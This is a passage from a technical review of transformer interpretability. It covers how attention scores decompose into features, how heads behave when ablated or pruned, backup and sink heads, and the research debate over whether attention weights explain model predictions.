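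One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The table shows how the score between the second "Mary" and "Sue" might break down. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows what Kamath and colleagues found.

| Feature at the second "Mary" | Feature at "Sue" | Strengths | Interaction | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
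| "Mary" | token after "Mary" | 2 × 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Mary" | name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 2 | 0 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | token after "Mary" | 1 × 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

About two thirds of the total of 4.6 comes from matching the exact word, as in literal induction, and one third from matching the kind of name. You can't tell from the attention weight alone that there were two reasons.

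Kamath and colleagues tested the second reason on a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally". They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores and only in 3 to 10 percent of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change that many heads because others started attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped.

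The method also revealed a mechanism the model uses to judge whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

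Splitting a score this way doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions. Explaining why a head attended most to "Sally" also requires knowing why the other tokens scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues still had to look for such reasons by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits scores in a related way in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, but it too works with scores before the softmax.

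### Why a head attended to the word "a"

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that would be hard to explain without features. HeadVis is an Anthropic tool for examining what a head does across many ordinary texts. One head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku attends mostly between places, people and teams. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, at the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

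The largest part of the score came from an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The Zambian feature was there because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and had written Zambian features to the residual stream at "a".

A count by word class would record this as attention to an article, even though information about Zambia caused it. This example is more specific than the comma that stores a review's sentiment, because the researchers identified both the head that wrote the information and the head that responded to it.

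Luger and colleagues had already noticed that this head tends to attend to things that don't belong with the current word, which is consistent with it matching Ivory Coast to Zambia. From "Madrid", for example, it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. They call this same-set suppression and tested it on 185 sentences, each listing five cities and saying that all of them are in one country, although one is not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

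In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, that average falls to −0.47, while the average for a country and cities elsewhere is close to zero. The head therefore gives low scores to a country's own cities, which leaves more attention for cities in other countries.

To check that the same mechanism caused the attention to "a", Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". The weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so most drew more attention to "a" than Zambia did, but usually far less than Ivory Coast. Same-set suppression explains the low value for Zambia better than the high value for Ivory Coast. The head also behaved less consistently in ordinary text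 than in the test sentences, and some of its strongest examples didn't involve places.

### One head with several jobs

Counts of heads usually give each head a single label, such as "positional" or "retrieval". Luger and colleagues examined a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku for which no single label would work. Earlier research had found that it helps measure the width of a line of text, so that the model knows when to start a new one. Across ordinary text, it does three things:

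- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps it compute the line's width.
- At the second part of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776", it attends to the first part.
- At the later part of a long word, such as the "ability" of "interpretability", it attends to the earlier part.

The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three jobs, so the jobs differ inside the head as well as in the text. Later components can also distinguish the jobs, because a head can write in many directions. A single feedforward unit always writes in the same direction, so other units have to indicate which of its meanings applies.

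Most counts would put these jobs in different categories. Two of them connect neighbouring pieces of a word or number and would look like attention to the previous token. A census that treats every line break as a sink, as Oskin's does, would record the third as idling, even though the head is measuring something.

Knowing the head's jobs still doesn't make it fully predictable. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Years up to 1999 split into the same kinds of tokens, and neither the attention patterns nor the features had suggested a limit at 1986.

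Some heads that appear to perform several functions may perform only one. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its letter. The texts in which the head was most active included a sentiment-labelling task and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it to where the model was about to use it.

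The features differed in each kind of text. But when Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the answer-selection head's key matrix, it landed close to other features that mark relevant content, although these are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. This suggests that the head treats them all alike. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features that landed near a year feature were all about years. Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably does one general job, but they have examined only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test it. The heads that check whether a banana is yellow may also do a more general job, because Kamath and colleagues saw them respond the same way to whether 18 + 5 is 23.

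A narrow definition can also miss a job that a head does. The usual induction score counts only exact repetitions, but Luger and colleagues found heads that match more loosely, mostly in the middle layers. One of them matches rhymes. When a line of verse ended in "gleam", the head attended to the line break after an earlier "dream". The query had a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key had a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score would not count these matches, so a count based on it understates how many heads do some form of induction.

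The opposite problem would arise if several heads shared a job and no single head showed it clearly. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes one attempt to find better units than heads, in which a team at Fudan University replaced the attention layers of Qwen3 1.7B with parts meant to be easier to interpret. If such units describe attention better than heads do, researchers will have to recalculate any share based on counting heads.

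## What happens when heads are removed or replaced

Attention weights, value vectors and features describe what a head reads and writes. To find out whether the model needs the head, researchers remove it, or put something simpler in its place, and measure how much worse the model gets. What a small loss means depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | What remains of the head | What a small loss suggests |
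|---|---|---|
| Zero output | Nothing | The model can do without the head |
| The head's average output | The part that is the same for every text | The head doesn't need to respond to the text |
| The head's output on an unrelated text | A normal output about the wrong text | The head's information about this text isn't needed |
| The head's average attention pattern | The values, read from fixed places | The head doesn't need to choose where to read |
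| An attention pattern from a program | The values, read where a simple rule points | The rule describes well enough where to read |

Zeroing a head's output is the simplest option, but it can make the head look more important than it is. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to one number in the residual stream on every text, give or take 0.1. The later layers learned to work with the 3.0 in place. Replacing the head's output with its average changes that number by at most 0.1, while zeroing changes it by about 3. Zeroing could therefore do a lot of damage even though the head carries almost no information about the text. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend averages because they are less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal use.

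Zeroing can also make a head look less important than it is. The model normalises its final vector before scoring the possible next tokens. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so normalisation enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in the right token's score $z$:

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\, z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

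Here $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's contribution to the score. If the head contributes 0.5 to a score of 10 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.31. For one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it helped most, zeroing its output shortened the final vector every time. Replacing its output with one from another text shortened the vector 91 percent of the time.

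### The pruning studies of 2019

The idea that most heads are dispensable goes back to two studies of translation models and BERT. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used learned gates. They took an English-to-Russian model whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, had 48 heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and trained the encoder further with a penalty for open gates:

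$$\text{loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

The gates ended up almost fully open or fully closed, and a larger $\lambda$ closed more of them. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, leaving only four heads lowered the score by 0.25 points.

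Voita and colleagues had already labelled the heads by function. Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring word at least 90 percent of the time. Syntactic heads matched a grammatical relation clearly better than a fixed distance did. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. The positional and syntactic heads survived pruning longest, and a model with 17 heads still had at least one head for every labelled function. (Kadem and Zheng's review says that positional heads were among the least important in this study, which is the reverse of what it found.)

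As heads were removed, some of their functions moved to the remaining heads during the extra training. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well. Ten is therefore the number of heads the encoder can function with after extra training, which may be far fewer than it originally used.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads without retraining the model. In an English-to-French model, they removed each of the encoder's 96 heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it. They then removed increasing numbers of heads from across the whole model, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive. The translation model could lose about 20 percent of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT could lose about 40 percent on a test of whether one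 sentence follows from another. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

More than 90 percent of the encoder's heads seem unnecessary when judged one at a time, but the model as a whole needed most of its heads. It was especially sensitive to losing heads in the attention that reads the source sentence while writing the translation. Reducing the last layer of this attention to its single best head lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by 13.56 points, whereas one head was enough in most other layers. These heads fetch content by any definition, because the translation can draw on the source sentence only through them.

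### Backup heads

Because heads can be redundant, removing them one at a time can give very different results from removing many together. Suppose a model has 20 heads in ten pairs, and either head in a pair can do the pair's job alone. Removing any single head would do no harm, so none of the 20 would seem to matter. A researcher could also remove ten together without loss, but only by taking one from each pair. Removing ten at random would leave a head for every job only 0.6 percent of the time.

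The best-known real case is in the smallest GPT-2, which completes "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Alice". Three heads do most of the copying. When researchers remove them, other heads, called backup heads, copy the name instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to find the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone put a backup above an ordinary head only 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Removing the three main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their effect had grown, raised the figure to 94 percent.

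*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. But some apparent compensation may involve no backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that other heads often oppose the removed head in the intact model. Suppose the main heads add 3 to the score for "Alice" and another head responds to their output by subtracting 1. Removing the main heads also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The model seems to have repaired a third of the damage, although no head has taken over the job.

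Rushing and Nanda found that, on ordinary text, the rest of the model often makes up for part of a removed head's contribution, but the amount varies widely from token to token. Normalisation alone may account for about 30 percent of this compensation. A small loss from removing one head can therefore mean that the head does little, that another head replaces it, or that an opposing head stops contributing.

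A model may also have more heads than there are features to detect. In the artificial task of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the number of removable heads was close to the number of heads minus the number of hidden features. With 16 heads and 10 features, about six heads could be removed.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of heads that are sufficient for a task in four Llama 3 models. They trained gates for all heads at once, leaving the models' own parameters unchanged, once with mild pressure to open the gates and once with mild pressure to close them. A head that stays open under pressure to close helps with the task, one that closes under pressure to open interferes with it, and one that follows the pressure both times is irrelevant. By this test, 25.6 percent of heads helped with questions about syntax, 27.4 percent with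 commonsense questions and 52.6 percent with mathematics.

The set of helpful heads changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure from ten random starting points, and those averages don't show how much. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Heads that helped in every run | Heads that helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
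| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

More runs could only widen these gaps. Still, the syntax row suggests that many different sets of heads can do the task, and that almost no head belongs to all of them. If so, a head's importance depends on which other heads are still working, and there is no single figure for the share of heads that matter.

### Fixed patterns and programs

Replacing a head's attention pattern is a narrower test than removing the head, because the head's value and output matrices keep working. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's pattern over many texts and used that average for every input. They tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, training a small classifier on top for each task. Using fixed patterns in half the heads made little difference, and using them in all the heads lowered scores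 by 8 percent on average. The table shows results on four of the tasks for the smaller RoBERTa, along with the effect of zeroing every head.

| Task | Original | All patterns fixed | All heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

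The last two tasks hardly need attention, since the model does well on them with no working heads. Any single head would look dispensable there. Finding names does need attention, but about 91 percent of attention's benefit remains when the attention patterns are fixed across sentences. Only 58 percent remains for judging acceptability, so grammar depends more on attention patterns that change with each sentence.

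A fixed attention pattern can still carry content, as in previous-token heads, and in about 90 percent of the averaged patterns tokens attended largely to themselves or their neighbours. Hassid and colleagues therefore measured how much these models depend on attention that varies with the input. The better models lost more performance when averaged patterns replaced their own, so stronger models today may depend more on input-dependent attention.

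Hayes and colleagues used substitutes that respond to the text, which were Python programs that a language model had written to imitate attention patterns. On simple children's stories, the best program for each head overlapped with the real pattern (by the measure of fit described earlier) by an average of 69 percent in the smallest GPT-2, 74 percent in TinyLlama 1.1B and 79 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. (An appendix gives 61 and 67 percent for the first two.) For 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 percent of TinyLlama's, the best program had been written for a different head. The programs seem to capture patterns that many heads share more than patterns specific to one head.

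Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with programs, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the stories rose by as little as 16 percent on average. When they gave each head a program from the wrong category, for example a grammatical rule for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent by the time they had replaced 5 to 10 percent of the heads.

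An idle head could also produce that contrast, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the right programs capture what the heads do. A wrong program would make an idle head add noise, as happened in Mistral-7B when Oskin moved attention from sinks to recent tokens. The categories also overlapped more than Hayes and colleagues intended, though that should have made the wrong programs less harmful.

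Zeroing the same heads is a better comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, zeroing heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were zeroed or replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the best-matched heads are largely attention sinks that the model could almost do without, and that the programs are useful only for the heads replaced later.

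This is plausible, because a head that nearly always attends to the first token is the easiest to imitate. It fits TinyLlama better than the other two models, where zeroing was worse from the start. The first-token heads may occasionally do something useful that the programs reproduce, or they may write a constant that later layers depend on, like the 3.0 in the earlier example. Substituting each head's average output would distinguish these possibilities, but Hayes and colleagues didn't try it.

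They also argue that programs can almost completely capture the role of up to 30 to 40 percent of heads, because replacing that many barely lowered scores on multiple-choice questions. Those scores are weak evidence for such a strong claim. On the same questions, the models did about as well with heads deleted as with heads replaced, until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone.

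### Deleting the heads with the strongest sinks

If sink heads are nearly removable, deleting them should shrink a model with little loss of accuracy. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models by zeroing one head at a time. Zeroing a head that put most of its attention on the start marker hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Zeroing a head with a weak sink had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

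They then zeroed the heads with the strongest sinks together, sparing the first and last layers. With 12.5 percent of heads gone, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8 to 64.1 percent in Gemma 3 4B. This worked better than two common pruning methods based on the size of weights and activations. But tests that require the model to write out an answer gave a different picture of the same deletion in Qwen3 4B:

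| Test | Original | 12.5% of heads deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice tests, average | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 44.2% | 37.6% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 75.0% | 54.3% |
| GSM8K (word problems in mathematics) | 86.1% | 31.7% |

Removing these heads may cause small errors that barely affect the multiple-choice average but build up over a long GSM8K answer, so the drop on GSM8K doesn't have to mean that the model can't reason properly without them. If pruning caused an error that ruined the solution at one token in 200, only about 37 percent of 200-token solutions would avoid one, which happens to be the share of its GSM8K score that Qwen3 kept. The other models lost less on GSM8K, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 49.1 to 44.5 percent.

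The way Sok and colleagues chose the heads also favours multiple choice, because they measured sinks on MMLU questions just as the model was about to answer. A head that idles then may be active halfway through a calculation. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* describes earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which a head's usefulness depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code.

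The inactive-heads paper deals with this by choosing a new set of heads for every input. It compares twelve signs of inactivity in 14 models and counts how many heads it can zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1 percent of the original. Ranking heads by attention to the first token allowed it to zero 4.6 percent on average. The best of the other signs for each model allowed 12.2 percent. The comparison is a little generous to the second figure, because it takes the best of eleven signs on the same test. In most models, though, the best sign was one the paper defines simply as a small output compared with other heads in the layer:

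$$\text{relative output}(h) = \frac{\text{average length of head } h\text{'s output}}{\text{mean of that length over the layer's heads}}$$

The strength of a head's attention sink doesn't determine the size of its output, because value vectors differ in length and can cancel each other out. In the OLMo 2 models, at most 2 percent of heads could be removed when selected by sink strength, compared with 8 to 21 percent when selected by small output.

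In Llama 3.1 8B, a head can be a sink without being inactive. Barbero and colleagues found that 46 percent of the model's heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The experiments in the inactive-heads paper could zero only 17 percent of heads at a time without exceeding the paper's limit. When Sok and colleagues permanently deleted the 25 percent of heads with the strongest sinks, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3 to 52.4 percent and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Many sink heads must therefore do something useful with the rest of their attention, or in the places where they don't idle.

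Removing only the sink's contribution is a more precise test than removing whole heads. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in two models and left the heads otherwise intact. Performance dropped negligibly, and it stayed the same or improved slightly when the change was limited to heads with more than 0.75 of their attention on the first token. This supports the view that attention on the sink is idle, though Cunningham and Muça Cirone saw perplexity rise steadily in Llama 3.1 8B when they shrank the same vector. Even if attention on the sink is idle, that doesn't imply that the heads themselves are. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) tested head removal in models that handle several kinds of media. Removing some heads improved performance, while removing others with similar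 sink scores lowered it.

### From removable to bookkeeping

The share of heads a model can lose doesn't tell us what share handles position, grammar or nothing at all, because removable heads can also serve content and the model may need some of the heads that track position or grammar.

A head that can be removed with little effect may still carry content, either because another head carries the same content or because the test doesn't require it. GPT-2's backup heads copy names, which clearly involves retrieving content, yet removing one from the intact model changes little. Masking retrieval heads severely reduced performance on the needle test but made little difference when Mistral 7B answered knowledge questions without writing out its steps.

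Attention heads can look nearly useless when a test presents a task only through examples, even if the model needs them to follow written instructions. Nam and colleagues trained gates to close heads in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B so that it could still infer a task from examples but could no longer follow written instructions. They then tested the model on converting between singular and plural, a task they had left out of the training. Closing the heads reduced accuracy from 98 to 92 percent when the model was given examples, but from 98 percent to zero when it was given an instruction.

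However, some heads that select by position or grammar are among the hardest to remove. In a small translation encoder from 2019, the positional and syntactic heads that Voita and colleagues found were the last to be pruned. The later BERT study mentioned earlier found no such preference for complex linguistic patterns among the surviving heads. But positional heads can be just as important in newer models. Li found that flattening one previous-token head in Llama 3 8B tripled the loss on repeated sequences.

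The evidence that a head is idle is strongest when its output is small on many kinds of text and when removing it along with the other candidates does not hurt performance, including on tests that require long written answers. The inactive-heads paper measures outputs and removes many heads at once, but it relies on multiple-choice tests, so its average of 12 percent could be lower on harder tasks. The paper also identifies idle heads separately for each input, so a head that counts as idle on one question may retrieve content on the next.

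## Whether attention weights explain an output

Removing a head shows whether a model needs it for a task, but people often look at attention to find out why a model gave a particular answer. They usually use a heat map, which colours each input word by its attention weight. If the map highlights "waste" in a film review that the model judged negative, a reader may conclude that the word caused the verdict. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether that conclusion is justified.

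### Very different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models that use attention only once. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions, computes a vector for each word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has only one set of attention weights to show as a heat map, unlike in a transformer.

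The paper's premise was that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. It used two such measures, the gradient, which is how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, and the effect of deleting the word. On long film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, meaning the two rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of word pairs, where chance would give half. The correlation between attention and deletion was about 0.30. When the task was to tell posts about hockey from posts about baseball, the correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. On all but one of the datasets, deletion agreed considerably better with gradients than with attention.

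They also expected very different weights to change the prediction. To test this, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights among the words of that review typically changed the output by 0.006. For many texts, the search found weights that had almost no overlap with the originals.

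As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the final layer would score the vectors at "was", "a" and "waste" individually as −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any weighted average lies between −4.7 and −4.5, so the output stays between 0.009 and 0.011 whatever the weights are. The vectors are this similar because the recurrent network has already carried information about the verdict to every position in the text. If each vector held only its own word, the scores might be 0, 0 and −6. A weight of 0.77 on "waste" would then give an output of 0.01, and moving all the weight to "was" would raise it to 0.5.

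The experiments fit this account. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention weights also mattered more on hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the answer, and shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot.

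### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed.

The main models tested attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and the tests examined the second step. Erasing the most attended sentence changed the model's decision in only 9 to 14 percent of texts across four datasets, even though the texts typically had ten or fewer sentences. Erasing a random sentence changed the decision even less often, so the weights carried some information.

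A text about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so erasing any one of them may not change a model's decision. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. They also tried ordering the items by gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the texts where the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

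As in the first study, much of the problem arose before the attention layer. Models in which each word's vector could include information only from nearby words needed far fewer removals than recurrent models. When the vectors included no information from other words, ordering the removals by attention worked about as well as ordering them by gradient, or better.

### An explanation or the explanation

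Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes attention, so no actual model attended this way. Finding other weights that give the same output also doesn't make the original weights wrong, since attention might provide one explanation among several.

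They argued more broadly that the answer depends on what we want from an explanation. A plausible explanation gives people a convincing reason for the output, and testing it means asking people, which neither side had done. A faithful explanation identifies what caused the output. They agreed that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, its attention doesn't reveal the link between input and output, so they proposed four tests with better controls.

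"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether models need attention by retraining them with equal weights on all words. F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news datasets. The paper drops both news datasets from its later tests, because attention that a model doesn't need can't explain much about it.

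The second test measured how much the weights normally vary when the same model is trained from different random starting points. They stayed much the same on sentences from film reviews but varied widely on notes about patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights on those notes less remarkable.

In the third test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights point to informative words, they should help it. The fourth test was a trained adversary, a complete model that learns to match the original's predictions while attending elsewhere:

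$$\text{loss} = \text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in weights}$$

The table shows the F1 of the simpler model with weights from each source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
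| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, so they are far from arbitrary. The adversary did poorly except on anemia, and Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversary's weights are not an equally good explanation.

However, the result for full reviews can also support the other side. The adversary that produced those weights classified the reviews about as well as the original model, with an F1 of 0.905. A recurrent model can therefore predict well while attending to words that are poor clues to the verdict. Ordinary training produced informative weights here, but accurate predictions don't guarantee them. In addition, the third test measures whether the words are informative, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A word can be a good clue to the verdict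 even if the original model relied on something else.

Whether attention weights explain an output also depends on the type of attention. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information each vector holds about the model's output. With a recurrent encoder and additive attention, which scores words with a small neural network, the vectors with the highest weights tended to be the most informative. In their classifiers, the weights from scaled dot-product attention, the kind transformers use, were a less reliable indicator of which vectors were informative. When weights were nearly equal, their order did not indicate which vector held more information.

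### What carries over to transformers

These experiments mostly used recurrent classifiers with one or two attention layers, so their numbers don't apply directly to transformers. But transformers have the same underlying problem, because most of their heads also read vectors that already mix information from several positions. Value vectors also differ in length, so a large attention weight on a short vector can have little effect on the head's output.

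The adversarial experiment is harder to repeat on a transformer, which has hundreds of heads and so no single set of weights to replace. Changing the weights in an early layer also changes the queries and keys in later layers, and therefore their attention weights. The output of a model that predicts one of tens of thousands of possible next tokens may also be easier to disturb than that of a model that classifies text as "positive" or "negative".

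In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested the simplest heat map, the attention weights from the last layer, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. In one test, they blanked out words at random, with highly scored words more likely to be kept, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. In the other, they made highly scored words more likely to be blanked out and measured the damage to the prediction. They adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. Without this adjustment, random scores had beaten attention 0.132 to 0.052 on film reviews, largely because they kept 80 words on average while attention kept 17.

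| Average over both models | Attention | Random scores | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping highly scored words | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Removing highly scored words | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Attention did nearly as well as the best method at finding words that preserve the prediction. But removing the words it ranked highly did no more damage than removing random ones, perhaps because other words supplied the same information. The last layer is also a poor place to look, because earlier heads may already have moved the important information to other positions.

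Attention is easier to compare with effect in a mathematical example, because the inputs have a known structure. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves, which are equations of a certain cubic type, as rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input was 128 numbers computed from the curve, one for each whole number from 1 to 128, and the models were right about 99 percent of the time.

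Konda measured an input's effect by taking a rank-1 curve, replacing the model's vector at one position with the vector from a rank-0 curve, and recording how far the output moved from the rank-1 curve's output toward the rank-0 curve's. An effect of 1 would mean the output moved all the way to the rank-0 curve's output.

| Position | Attention in one first-layer head | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
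| 31 | under 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 47 | under 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 0.101 | under 0.01 |

The position with the largest effect got less than 1 percent of this head's attention, while the one that got 10 percent had hardly any effect. The table shows that this head's weights would be a poor guide to which inputs matter. It doesn't show that the model ignores position 31, because one of the layer's three other heads may attend to it.

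The attention weights could suggest which kind of input matters, even though they ranked the individual primes badly. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the others, and the numbers at prime positions determine all the rest.

### Pushing attention toward function tokens

If attention weights determined how much the model benefits from a token, raising them for useful tokens should help. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya tried this with articles, prepositions and punctuation, which according to the function token hypothesis gather useful context. They added a bonus $\delta$ to the score of every such token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax:

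$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + B_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im} + B_m}}, \qquad B_j = \delta \text{ for function tokens and } 0 \text{ for others}$$

With the largest bonus, 2, average attention on function tokens five places back rose by 16 to 24 percent in the two models with reported figures. That is surprisingly little, because this bonus multiplies a function token's weight relative to other tokens by 7.4. For OPT-1.3B, the starting value of 0.0113 is the same as the paper's average for all tokens at that distance, so the reported averages may include tokens that got no bonus, and the real shift could be larger.

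The results differed between models:

| Model | Runs with different random seeds | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gains of up to 2.8 points at short distances, losses of up to 1.5 at longer ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't determine how well it does it. Their evidence is limited. The models have at most 3.2 billion parameters, and two runs are too few to establish the harm in the larger LLaMA. They checked for the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so attention may not have shifted much at 40 to 90 tokens, where they also report no benefit. They also report the results in points of "degradation", which they define elsewhere as the decline of attention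 with distance. If the outcome is itself a measure of attention, it is weak evidence about the models' predictions.

Even a clear null result would show only that the bonus has no net effect. The bonus applies equally to every head, including heads that were idling or attending to something else, so it could help the few heads that use function tokens and disrupt the others by the same amount.

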